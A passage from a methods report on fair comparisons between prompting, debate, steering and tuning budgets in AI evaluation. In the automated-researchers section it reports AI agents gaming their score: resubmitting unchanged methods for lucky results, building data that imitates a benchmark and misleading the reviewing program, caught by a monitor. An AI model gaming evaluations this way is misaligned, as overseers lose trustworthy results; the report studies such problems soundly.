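2. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer in two rounds of speeches. In debate, a critic first decides whether it agrees with the answer, and then both sides argue.
3. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the speeches, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.
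4. Hidden tests (for 976 programming problems) or an exact solution (for 120 logic puzzles) show whether the label is right.

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". A label's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is how often the judge is right when it uses the label, and recall *R* is the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. If 74 percent of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74 percent. Its macro-F1 is only 42.5 percent, because its F1 is 85 percent for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

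Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points with three of the five debater-judge pairs and made no significant difference with the other two. It helped mainly by leading judges to approve fewer wrong answers.

#### The same prompt for both, with unequal effects

Both conditions used the same judge prompt, which required the judge to work through an example itself, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a specific failing input before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

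The researchers began to suspect this prompt because, in some programming debates, the judge overruled both debaters when they were right about the answer. It did so with a counterexample it had made up, often through faulty arithmetic. The researchers removed all four instructions, had the judge label every answer again, and repeated the experiment with a larger judge. The table gives macro-F1 for the programming problems. The debater was always Qwen3.5-122B, and the judge was either Qwen3.5-35B or Qwen3.5-122B.

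| What the judge reads | Smaller judge, original prompt | Smaller judge, simpler prompt | Larger judge, original prompt | Larger judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 14.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

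The leads come from unrounded scores, so they can differ slightly from the differences between rows.

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt raised consultancy by about 8 points and debate by just over 1, so debate's lead fell by almost half. The researchers had expected the opposite from a fix based on debate transcripts. They saw the drop because they applied the change to every condition. If they had rerun only the debates, they would have compared the new debate score of 84.7 with the old consultancy score of 69.2 and reported a lead of 15.5 points.

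Elasky and colleagues suggest that the original instructions led a small judge to reject correct answers when it saw arguments from only one side. A critic that endorsed the answer would have given the judge a reason to accept it. The larger judge was capable enough not to need this help, so the wording hardly affected it.

Both formats used the same judge prompt, but it suited one better than the other. A reader who checked only that the prompts matched would have missed the problem.

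The simpler prompt isn't neutral either, since it lowered the scores in all four formats by 2.4 to 6.9 points when gpt-oss-20B was the judge. Part of the loss came from formatting, because the scoring program could read only 87 percent of the debate verdicts, down from over 99 percent. Debate had no significant lead with that judge under either prompt.

A fairer rule might be to give each condition the judge prompt under which it scores highest. With the smaller Qwen judge, both conditions score higher under the simpler prompt, so the gap between their best versions is also 7.3 points. This rule makes sense here because the judge is part of both procedures and hidden tests check whether it is right. For the imaginary team, however, the judge's ratings are the measurement, so choosing a separate judge prompt to maximise each condition's score would mean measuring the two conditions by different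 standards.

#### What survived

Debate's lead with the smaller judge was still clearly significant under the simpler prompt, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 10.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the robust estimate for this pair of models. Two prompts are too few to estimate how much the lead varies across reasonable judge prompts, but 7.3 is a better guide than 14.0. Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the leads of 14.0 and 15.7 points on those puzzles may also depend on the wording.

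The larger judge's 1.9-point lead was not significant (interval −0.5 to 4.4). The result isn't strong evidence against using debate to help weak judges, because the judge in that test was the same model as the debaters.

The critic's opening statement was more reliable. When the judge read it alongside the answer, macro-F1 rose by 18.5, 10.1, 4.6 and 5.7 points in the table's four columns, all significant gains. The rest of the debate added nothing measurable. The result that still holds for this model family and these programming problems is therefore that one independent critique helps the judge, by an amount that depends on the judge and its prompt.

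Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. But removing the four instructions raised the judge's score on the answer alone by 8.5 points, so a discouraging judge prompt can create part of the critic's apparent advantage.

#### The objection about forced false advocacy

Many earlier debate studies, including the one by Khan and colleagues, told the consultant which answer to defend. Critics object that this makes consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant has to argue for answers it would never have given.

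Suppose the judge believes every consultant. If the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, the judge will be right 50 percent of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 74 percent of the time, the judge will be too. The baseline gains 24 points from a change in the consultant's instructions, although the judge is no better at spotting mistakes. When researchers assign the answers in a debate, one debater also has to argue for a wrong answer, but the other always argues for the right one.

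Open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer, avoids this problem. Elasky and colleagues use it and cite a 2024 post by Fabien Roger for the idea. Their critic can also agree with the proposer, so neither condition involves forced advocacy. Debate still helped with three of the five pairs, and forced advocacy can't explain those gains.

Assigning answers is reasonable when the question is how well a procedure protects a judge against a deceptive adviser, because that test should include a model that deliberately argues for something false. Open consultancy is the better baseline for testing whether a critic improves on the advice a model would normally give. A paper that assigns the answers should therefore not present its result as a comparison with ordinary advice.

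### Steering against prompting

Activation steering usually adds a vector to the activations, changing **h** to **h** + α**v**, where **v** is a direction associated with some concept and α is the strength.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response. A judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for how present the concept was, how well the response addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is close to zero if any one of them is.

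Prompting averaged 0.894 across the Gemma-2 models tested. The best steering method, which the paper introduced, averaged 0.543, and DiffMean averaged 0.239. DiffMean subtracts the average signal on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then steers along the difference.

Prompting won although it had received less tuning. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers used it unchanged. For each steering method, they tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that did best on five instructions and tested it on five others. The extra tuning favoured steering, so it can't explain why prompting won. More work on the prompts would probably have widened the gap.

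#### Was steering given a fair chance?

One of the steering methods did have a serious handicap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. An automatic system had labelled these features, and *AxBench* took its concepts from the labels. The prompting condition received the label itself, while the SAE condition strengthened the feature that had been given that label. If the label was wrong, the steered model wrote about something else and scored badly. SAEs averaged 0.165, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the low score.

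In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to give SAEs a better chance. They labelled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters, and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, the SAE scores reached the level that *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

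But that LoRA score came from the old concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so the new test may be easier for every method. The study shows that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs, but it doesn't show that SAEs match fine-tuning on the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection matters to someone who studies how models work inside, but someone who only wants the model to behave differently has no reason to ignore the easier tool.

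Later steering methods have come closer to prompting or overtaken it. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the steering vector's strength and direction together and applied the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. The table gives overall scores from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
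| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Best version of the new method | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Steering now wins on two of the three models. But Bao and colleagues took both Gemma prompting scores from *AxBench*, while they tuned their own method's settings by grid search on a development set of three concepts. Researchers had spent more than a year improving steering, but the Gemma prompts had not been improved. Rewriting the prompts might not change the result for Gemma-2-2B, where the gap is 0.105, but it could easily change the result for Qwen, where the lead is only 0.042.

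In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model answer with a steering prompt, then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's effect on the model's internal signals. Their procedure can use judge models to remove training answers that lack the desired trait or make little sense. They report that the method compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on steering a model's persona. Filtering lets the method learn from the prompt's successes without its failures, so a matching prompting baseline would use the same judges to choose a better prompt.

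The choice of task also matters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a new steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models, but that prompting remained strongest on *AxBench*. Tuning the method's settings for each concept raised its *AxBench* scores by 0.14 to 0.19 compared with using the same settings for every concept. That gain is larger than steering's lead over prompting on either of the two models where Bao and colleagues found steering ahead.

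#### A prompting baseline with four to six rounds of work

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to strengthen their prompting baseline. They produced examples of bad answers for training safety detectors in two ways, by steering a model towards a fault and by prompting it to show the fault. They then trained a detector on each set and tested it on real answers.

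They revised the prompts over four to six rounds, reading a small sample of outputs each time. They added a definition of the fault, length limits and an explanation that the data would improve detectors, then froze the prompts. They warn that unoptimised prompts would probably have made steering's margin look larger.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For each fault, the researchers tried four steering methods at seven strengths, for a total of 28 versions.

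| Fault | Prompting | Best steering version | Versions that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness to a source | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Deshpande and colleagues report that the best steering version beats prompting on three of the four faults, but that only 29 of the 112 versions beat it. The headline result compares the best of 28 versions, picked by test score, with a single final prompt, so the winner's curse inflates it somewhat. Their results also allow a stricter comparison, which uses the test score of the version with the best validation score. Steering then still wins on sycophancy (0.771) and unfaithfulness (about 0.69), but it scores 0.988 on hallucination, slightly below prompting.

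The researchers may also have revised the prompts toward the wrong goal. They revised them until the outputs made sense and often showed the fault, yet across the steering versions, those that showed the fault more strongly tended to produce worse detectors. Variety in the examples helped predict a good detector, but the final prompts include no instruction to vary them, and the one for sycophancy limits each answer to two sentences. Revising the prompts based on the detector's score on development data might have worked better. Four to six rounds of revision made the baseline stronger than a first draft, but the researchers didn't select prompts by detector performance, as they did for steering when they tried 28 versions and kept the one that trained the best detector.

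### Finding the fault in a comparison

These disputes involve three different faults, and each needs its own check.

| Possible fault | What to run | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One side lacks information about the task | Both sides with and without that information | The gap shrinks when both have it |
| The judge prompt suits one format | Both sides under at least two judge prompts | One side's score moves much more than the other's |
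| One side had less tuning | The less-tuned side again, after revising it for the final score | Its score rises and the gap shrinks |

To run the first check, the imaginary team takes every requirement from the critique prompt and adds them as a list to the plain instruction. Suppose the plain instruction scores 78 without the list and 84 with it, while self-critique scores 85 without the list in its first prompt and 86 with it. Self-critique's lead then shrinks from 7 points to 2 when both methods get the list. Most of the benefit came from telling the model what to avoid, which the team could do without a second or third model call.

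The third check is necessary only if the side with more tuning wins. If the side with less tuning wins, as prompting did in *AxBench*, its win is still valid, and the measured margin may be too small.

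## Deciding what equal effort means

A team should keep revising the less-tuned side until both sides have had the same amount of work, which requires someone to decide how to measure that work. A *tuning budget* is the stated amount of prompt work that a condition receives, in attempts, scored items, hours or money. A *matched-effort baseline* is a baseline whose prompts received the same tuning budget and the same information as the proposed method's. Both definitions leave the unit open, and the choice of unit can change which method wins.

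### What a team could match

| Quantity | Why it matters | What can stay unequal after matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | Each attempt is another chance of a good or lucky score | Twenty small edits count as much as twenty fresh ideas |
| Development items scored | More items make it easier to recognise a good prompt | One item may take one model call or ten |
| Researcher hours | Reading failures takes time even if no prompt changes | A skilled writer achieves more in an hour |
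| Money | Users have to pay it too | A method with more calls per answer gets fewer attempts |
| Tokens at run time | Longer computation can improve answers by itself | All the prompt work done beforehand |
| Access to failures | Patching depends on it | How carefully someone reads each side's failures |
| Task information | A requirement can be worth more than the method | How well each prompt uses the information |
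| The writer's skill and stake | Inventors know their method and want it to win | Nobody can measure either one precisely |

These quantities can conflict. Suppose a debate needs four prompts: two for the debaters' opening speeches, one for the rebuttals and one for the judge. It takes five model calls per question, because each debater speaks twice and the judge decides once. A plain instruction needs one prompt and one call per question. The team tests every version of a prompt on 100 development questions and allows the plain instruction 20 versions, which takes 2,000 calls.

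Assume that the two methods are equally good with typical prompts and that each has a prompt spread of 4 points. Debate uses four prompts, whose effects are independent, add together, and have a spread of 2 points each. Ignoring item noise, the best-of-*k* formula gives the plain instruction an expected gain of 7.5 points from its 20 versions. The table shows how debate does under three definitions of equal effort.

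| What the team equalises | Versions of each debate prompt | Model calls for debate | Debate's gain | Debate's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions in total | 5 | 10,000 | 9.3 | +1.8 |
| Versions per prompt | 20 | 40,000 | 14.9 | +7.5 |
| Model calls | 1 | 2,000 | 0 | −7.5 |

All three budgets are equal in some sense, yet debate can win or lose by 7.5 points depending on the budget. Even in the first row, 20 versions help debate more than they help the plain instruction. Five versions of each of debate's four prompts make 625 possible combinations, and the team can pick the best version of each prompt separately.

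When the units conflict, a cautious team can start with the one that most favours the baseline, which in this example is model calls. If debate still wins, unequal tuning can't be the reason. If debate loses, the reason may just be its untuned prompts, so the team should also run the comparison under another unit and report both results.

### Tuning curves

Researchers can also report the score at many budgets. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed this for machine-learning experiments in which researchers try many settings and keep the best. The resulting tuning curve plots the expected best score against the number of attempts.

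The team doesn't have to repeat its search for every budget. Suppose it has scored *N* prompts, with scores *v*₁ ≤ *v*₂ ≤ … ≤ *v*_N. If it had tried only *k* of them, drawn at random, its best score would have averaged

Σ *v*ᵢ × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of *k*-sized sets in which prompt *i* is the best, since the other *k* − 1 prompts must then come from the *i* − 1 prompts below it.

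The invented example from the beginning of this report had five wordings of the plain instruction and five versions of the self-critique prompts. As percentages of answers free of sycophancy, the plain instruction's scores are 63, 66, 68, 70 and 88, and self-critique's are 75, 78, 80, 82 and 85. The formula gives these curves:

| Prompts tried per method | Plain instruction | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
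| 1 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| 3 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 85.0 |

Self-critique leads by 9 points with one attempt each, the two methods tie at four attempts, and the plain instruction leads at five. Two papers that each reported only one of these rows could reach opposite conclusions and both be accurate. In the case studies in *Show Your Work*, which model was best consistently depended on the budget.

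Researchers have disagreed about how to estimate the curve. The 2019 paper in effect drew prompts with replacement, so the same prompt could come up twice. It gave prompt *i* the weight (*i*/*N*)^*k* − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)^*k*. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. They derived an unbiased alternative, which is equivalent to the formula above. In the invented example, the choice of formula changes which method wins at five attempts. The older formula gives the plain instruction 81.9 and self-critique 83.8.

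The unbiased estimate is not necessarily better here, because its figure of 88.0 depends entirely on one outstanding wording, and another set of five might not contain one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. They suggest that low variance matters more than lack of bias. The team can avoid most of the problem by trying more prompts than the largest budget it wants to compare. With 20 scored prompts, the two formulas would differ much less at a budget of five.

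If the *v*ᵢ are development scores, the winner's curse also biases the curve. The team can remove this bias by ranking the prompts by development score but using their final test set scores in the formula.

However, the formula does not work for prompt patching because it assumes that attempts are interchangeable. In patching, someone writes each new patch after reading the previous prompt's failures.

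### "Tune with budget B, then deploy"

Zhang and colleagues define a target that does cover patching. Let *D* be the development items, and let *â*(*B*; *D*) be the prompt that a tuning procedure returns after spending budget *B* on them. The target is

θ(*B*) = E[μ(*W*, *â*(*B*; *D*))],

where *W* is a fresh item and μ is the expected score on it. The average runs over fresh items, over development sets the team might have drawn, and over any randomness in the tuning. θ(*B*) therefore describes the rule "tune with budget *B*, then deploy" and not the particular prompt that one run of the rule produced. Two methods get a fair comparison at budget *B* if each has its own θ(*B*).

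Their reporting method, SIREN, starts when the search is over:

1. The team freezes the shortlist of prompts that the search kept at each budget.
2. It takes a separate pool of items and splits it at random into two halves. It does this ten times.
3. In each split, it scores every shortlisted prompt on the first half and gives higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. It scores the prompts on the second half and takes the weighted average. No item is used for both choosing and scoring within a split.
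5. It averages the results of the ten splits.
6. It computes a confidence interval with a bootstrap, which gives the items random weights thousands of times and records how much the estimate moves. The calculation allows for an item's effect on the choice of prompts as well as on their scores, and doesn't require a new search.

The test on MMLU-Pro checked whether the tuned system beat the untuned default in 176 cases, covering 11 models, two subjects, two search programs and four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. The best observed score led to the same conclusion as the reference value in only 109 cases, while SIREN did so in 167. Most of the disagreements came from random search, where the best observed score agreed with the reference in 36 of 88 cases. Yi-1.5 scored 19.6 percent on mathematics with the default. At a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the best prompt from one search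 scored 21.4 percent, an apparent gain, but the reference value was 19.3 percent, below the default.

Most of the 67 disagreements arise because the reference and the best observed score measure different things, rather than from luck. The reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so a prompt that scores 40 percent gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30. It therefore reflects a typical shortlisted prompt, while the best observed score reflects the top one, and the two can disagree even when both are accurate. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the fresh-data value of its own rule. By that standard, the best observed score and SIREN each gave the right direction in 165 of 176 cases.

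Luck alone can still produce a false winner when one system is tested with more prompts than the other. In one simulation, every prompt for both systems had the same true score, and each system's reported score was its best on the same 500 items. The first system had three prompts. The second came out ahead 48 percent of the time when it also had three, 76 percent with ten, and 94 percent with fifty.

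SIREN's interval also leaves out variation between searches, which θ(*B*) includes, because it treats one completed search as fixed. In a small check, the researchers repeated the tuning with five development samples and two random seeds each. The single run's value was 0.47 points below the average of the repeated runs, but the interval for that difference ran from −3.0 to 1.9, too wide to show that the two agree within a point. When a person does the tuning, the equivalent check is for several people to tune the same method from scratch. Even two would show whether the result depends heavily on who wrote the prompts.

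### Equal tokens at run time

Tuning budgets cover the work done before the test. Self-critique and debate also use more computation on every answer, which alone can raise a score.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with repeated sampling, a simple alternative that asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated, including critiques and debate speeches, then compared the method's accuracy with that of repeated sampling at the same average number of tokens. The tests used 150 school mathematics problems and 150 competition problems, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

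The results for debate show how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and problems | Single answer | Debate | Repeated sampling at debate's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school | 72.0 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| 1.5B, competition | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.9 |
| 3B, school | 83.3 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| 3B, competition | 61.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Debate beat a single answer in every comparison but used eight to nine times as many tokens. Repeated sampling with a similar number of tokens scored higher than debate in four comparisons, though none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is good evidence that the extra tokens can explain debate's gain over a single answer, but weak evidence that debate does harm.

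Self-Refine, the self-correction method from the previous section, did worse. It used five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, yet its accuracy was identical in five of six settings and lower in the sixth. At 7 billion parameters, it was 3.6 and 6.3 points below repeated sampling. No method was significantly better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons showed a method doing significantly worse, but only two of these remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36 tests. With 150 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 or 6 points, so it can't rule out smaller benefits.

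In one comparison, only the last step varied. The model wrote eight answers, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the most common one. With the smallest model, using the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on school problems and 11.3 points higher on competition problems. With the largest model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Reflexion shows why a team should also record what its method does at run time. In Reflexion, the model checks its own answer and retries only if it marks the answer wrong. The smallest model marked all its first answers correct, so it never retried. It scored 74.0 percent on the school problems and looked efficient because it used hardly any extra tokens. When Mirzaei forced it to reflect and retry three times, its score fell to 71.3 percent. A self-critique method could fail in the same way, so the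 team should report how often the critique changes the answer.

The choice of effort measure matters fairly little here. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, but methods that reread drafts or speeches also process more input text. Counting that text widened the shortfall of the method that chooses among eight answers from 7.7 to 9.1 points on the school problems with the smallest model. Repeated samples can also be generated at the same time, while each critique can only be generated after a draft.

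This evidence applies only partly to safety. The models were small, and Mirzaei fixed each method's settings in advance without tuning them. More importantly, voting picks the most common answer, which is easy to find in mathematics but doesn't exist for eight paragraphs of business advice. The imaginary team could vote on a yes-or-no verdict. For open-ended advice, it could instead let the model reason privately under the plain instruction for about as many tokens as self-critique uses, then compare the final answers.

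### Automated researchers against people

Many of these quantities can differ at once, as a study from August 2026 shows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can develop training methods that reduce failures such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The methods are training programs rather than prompts, but the problem of unequal attempts is the same.

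For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Improvement on each benchmark was measured as a share of the maximum possible, (*score* − *baseline*)/(1 − *baseline*), where the baseline was the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve. A method also had to pass checks for large losses of general ability.

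The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The two sides had very different opportunities:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per failure | About 4 ideas on average | About 150 scored methods |
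| Feedback between attempts | None | Scores, and the other agents' results and code |
| Time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours for each of five agents |
| Pay or model fees | Up to $1,200 per idea | Up to about $960 per failure |

The costs are based on the study's hourly rates of $150 for a person and about $4 for an agent, and exclude the cost of the computers that trained the models. The agents had far more attempts and feedback than the people did, but a full run of five agents cost less than one idea from a person who used all eight hours.

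The number of attempts alone could produce a large gap. If scores for people's and agents' ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 ideas would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. This is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, because the agents' attempts built on one another and many scores were zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people could not iterate. They also note that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger incentives and more resources. They read the result as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. The claim that agents beat one-shot human ideas is well supported,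 but the study does not show that agents beat human researchers who can run experiments.

Another of its experiments comes closer to equal effort. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This time the agents could iterate in both groups, and the two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the human ideas scored lower in the first comparison largely because nobody had developed them further. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try.

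#### What the held-out tests repair

The researchers held out one further benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversations of one, three or five turns. Petri served as the final test because they had already used the held-out benchmark to choose the methods. In that test, the chosen methods reduced the target behaviour in almost every case.

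These tests are good evidence that the improvements over the untrained model are real. They matter because optimising a score can easily improve that score and little else. When agents optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winner achieved 70.9 percent of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0 and −11.9 percent on two others.

The held-out tests do not make the comparison with people fair, because that comparison used the benchmarks the agents had been optimising for. Scoring the best human ideas on the held-out benchmarks would have removed some of the agents' advantage from luck and overfitting, but the agents would still have had more attempts and more feedback.

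A lead on the optimised benchmarks may also matter less than it seems. For deception, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1 on Petri, where lower is safer. A method in the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to tell exactly where the gains level off, but most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking.

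#### Resubmitting in hope of a lucky score

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or misled the program that reviewed proposals. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of one that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

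When a team reruns an unchanged method, the scores differ only by chance, so keeping the higher one overstates the method's performance (the winner's curse). A human researcher can do the same by rerunning an evaluation that "looked off" and keeping the second result. A rerun should therefore count as an attempt in the tuning budget, and the team should average the scores of identical runs instead of choosing between them.

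### The case for leaving budgets unequal

Giving both methods the same number of attempts can hide an advantage that one of them has when prompts aren't tuned. In the tuning-curve example, self-critique scores 80 with one attempt and the plain instruction scores 71, so self-critique is the better choice for someone who will write one prompt and never test it. If a paper gives both methods five attempts and reports only the final scores, that person will see the plain instruction ahead by 3 points and choose the wrong method.

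Equal budgets can also waste effort. If a method has no settings worth adjusting, requiring its developers to spend another 20 hours on it adds work without improving the method or making the comparison fairer.

These are good arguments against reporting a single equal budget, but a team that uses unequal budgets should still report them. A claim that a method needs little tuning is about performance at the start of its tuning curve, so the team should test it by comparing both methods with first-draft prompts. It should also count tuning done in earlier studies, since prompts are often reused. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, adapted their debate prompts from Khan's team. A self-critique prompt that "needed no tuning" in the new study may likewise have gone through thirty revisions in an earlier one. A better test of how much tuning each method needs would be to ask someone new to write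 prompts for both, on a task that neither method's developers have worked on.

Plain instructions also benefit from earlier work, since years of public advice on prompting have gone into them, and nobody can measure how much that work adds up to. When a comparison is meant to show which method to use today, that advice is part of what a user gets. A team testing whether a new idea has potential might reasonably put more work into the new method than into its baseline, as long as it says so.

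### A minimum to match and disclose

A team can't match everything, but four things are cheap to match and affect the result directly:

- **Task information.** Both conditions get every requirement that the team knows about, including those it discovers while tuning.
- **Access to failures.** Someone reads the same number of failures from each condition.
- **The main tuning budget.** The team picks one unit before it starts and gives both conditions the same amount. For hand-written prompts, the number of versions tested on the same development items is the easiest to check.
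- **Selection and testing.** Both conditions use the same rule for choosing a prompt and the same final test set.

If the team wants to claim that the method's idea caused the gain, rather than the extra computation, it should also match run-time tokens. Otherwise it can report them. It should disclose the hours and money spent and who wrote the prompts, since these are hard to equalise. A colleague who expects the baseline to win can write the baseline's prompts, to reduce the effect of the writer's stake in the result.

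A disclosure for the imaginary team could fit in one table, here with invented figures:

| | Plain instruction | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompts | Colleague who doubts self-critique | Developer of the method |
| Earlier prompts reused | None | Critique prompt from a previous project |
| Versions tested, including reruns | 12 | 12 |
| Development answers scored | 2,400 | 2,400 |
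| Failures read | 60 | 60 |
| Hours of work | 9 | 14 |
| Model fees for tuning | $6 | $21 |
| Generated tokens per answer | 310 | 1,150 |
| Final test score, first draft | 76 | 79 |
| Final test score, tuned prompt | 84 | 85 |

Self-critique leads by 3 points with first-draft prompts and by 1 point after tuning, but it uses almost four times as many tokens per answer. Its first draft started from a critique prompt from an earlier project, so even the 3-point lead may overstate what a newcomer would gain.

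## Letting a program write the prompts

A colleague who doubts self-critique may write better or worse prompts than the method's developer. A team can give both people the same number of attempts, but not the same skill or motivation. In *automated prompt search*, a program proposes, scores and selects prompts in place of a person. If the team runs the same program on both conditions with the same budget and data, neither condition benefits from a more motivated author.

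Search is also fairly cheap. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports spending about $800 on 141 searches across eight models, including the tests of the original prompts, or less than $6 per search. But the team must still choose the starting prompts, the program, the budget and the score, and each of these choices can favour one method.

### How a search works

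In most search programs, a person supplies a seed prompt, often a single sentence, and a language model called the proposer writes new versions of it. The program runs the tested model with each version on development items, scores the answers and keeps the versions that do well. When the budget runs out, it returns the best one.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which searches for instructions and demonstrations together. It is part of DSPy, a software library for building systems that call a language model several times. With self-critique, which needs prompts for the draft, the critique and the rewrite, MIPRO would work as follows:

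1. It runs self-critique on training items and keeps the runs whose final answers score well. The drafts, critiques and rewrites from those runs become possible demonstrations, which it groups into sets.
2. The proposer reads a summary of the data, a summary of the procedure and some of the successful runs. It then writes several possible instructions for each of the three prompts.
3. The program chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations for each prompt and scores the combination on a small random batch of items.
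4. A statistical model uses the scores so far to predict which combinations are promising, and the program tries those next.
5. At intervals, the program scores the combination with the best average on the whole training set. At the end, it returns the best of these fully scored combinations.

The first step assumes that a good final answer came from good intermediate steps. A useless critique can therefore become a demonstration if the rewrite happens to score well.

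Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran each method five times on seven tasks, and MIPRO did best on five of them. Their results also show how much the seed prompt can matter. For a heart disease diagnosis task, the seed prompt gave no diagnostic criteria. Searching for instructions alone changed accuracy from 26.8 percent to 25.8 percent, while searching for demonstrations alone raised it to 79.2 percent.

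GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, automates prompt patching:

1. It divides the development items into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the seed on every selection item.
2. It picks a prompt to revise. A prompt qualifies if it has the top score on at least one selection item and no other prompt is better overall on an item-by-item comparison. GEPA draws one of these at random, favouring prompts that lead on many items. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive this way because it handles a few hard items well.
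3. It runs that prompt on a few feedback items. A model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written comments from the grader, then rewrites the prompt. If the method has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same few items. If the score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to its pool and scores it on the whole selection set.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

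### What search does to a ranking

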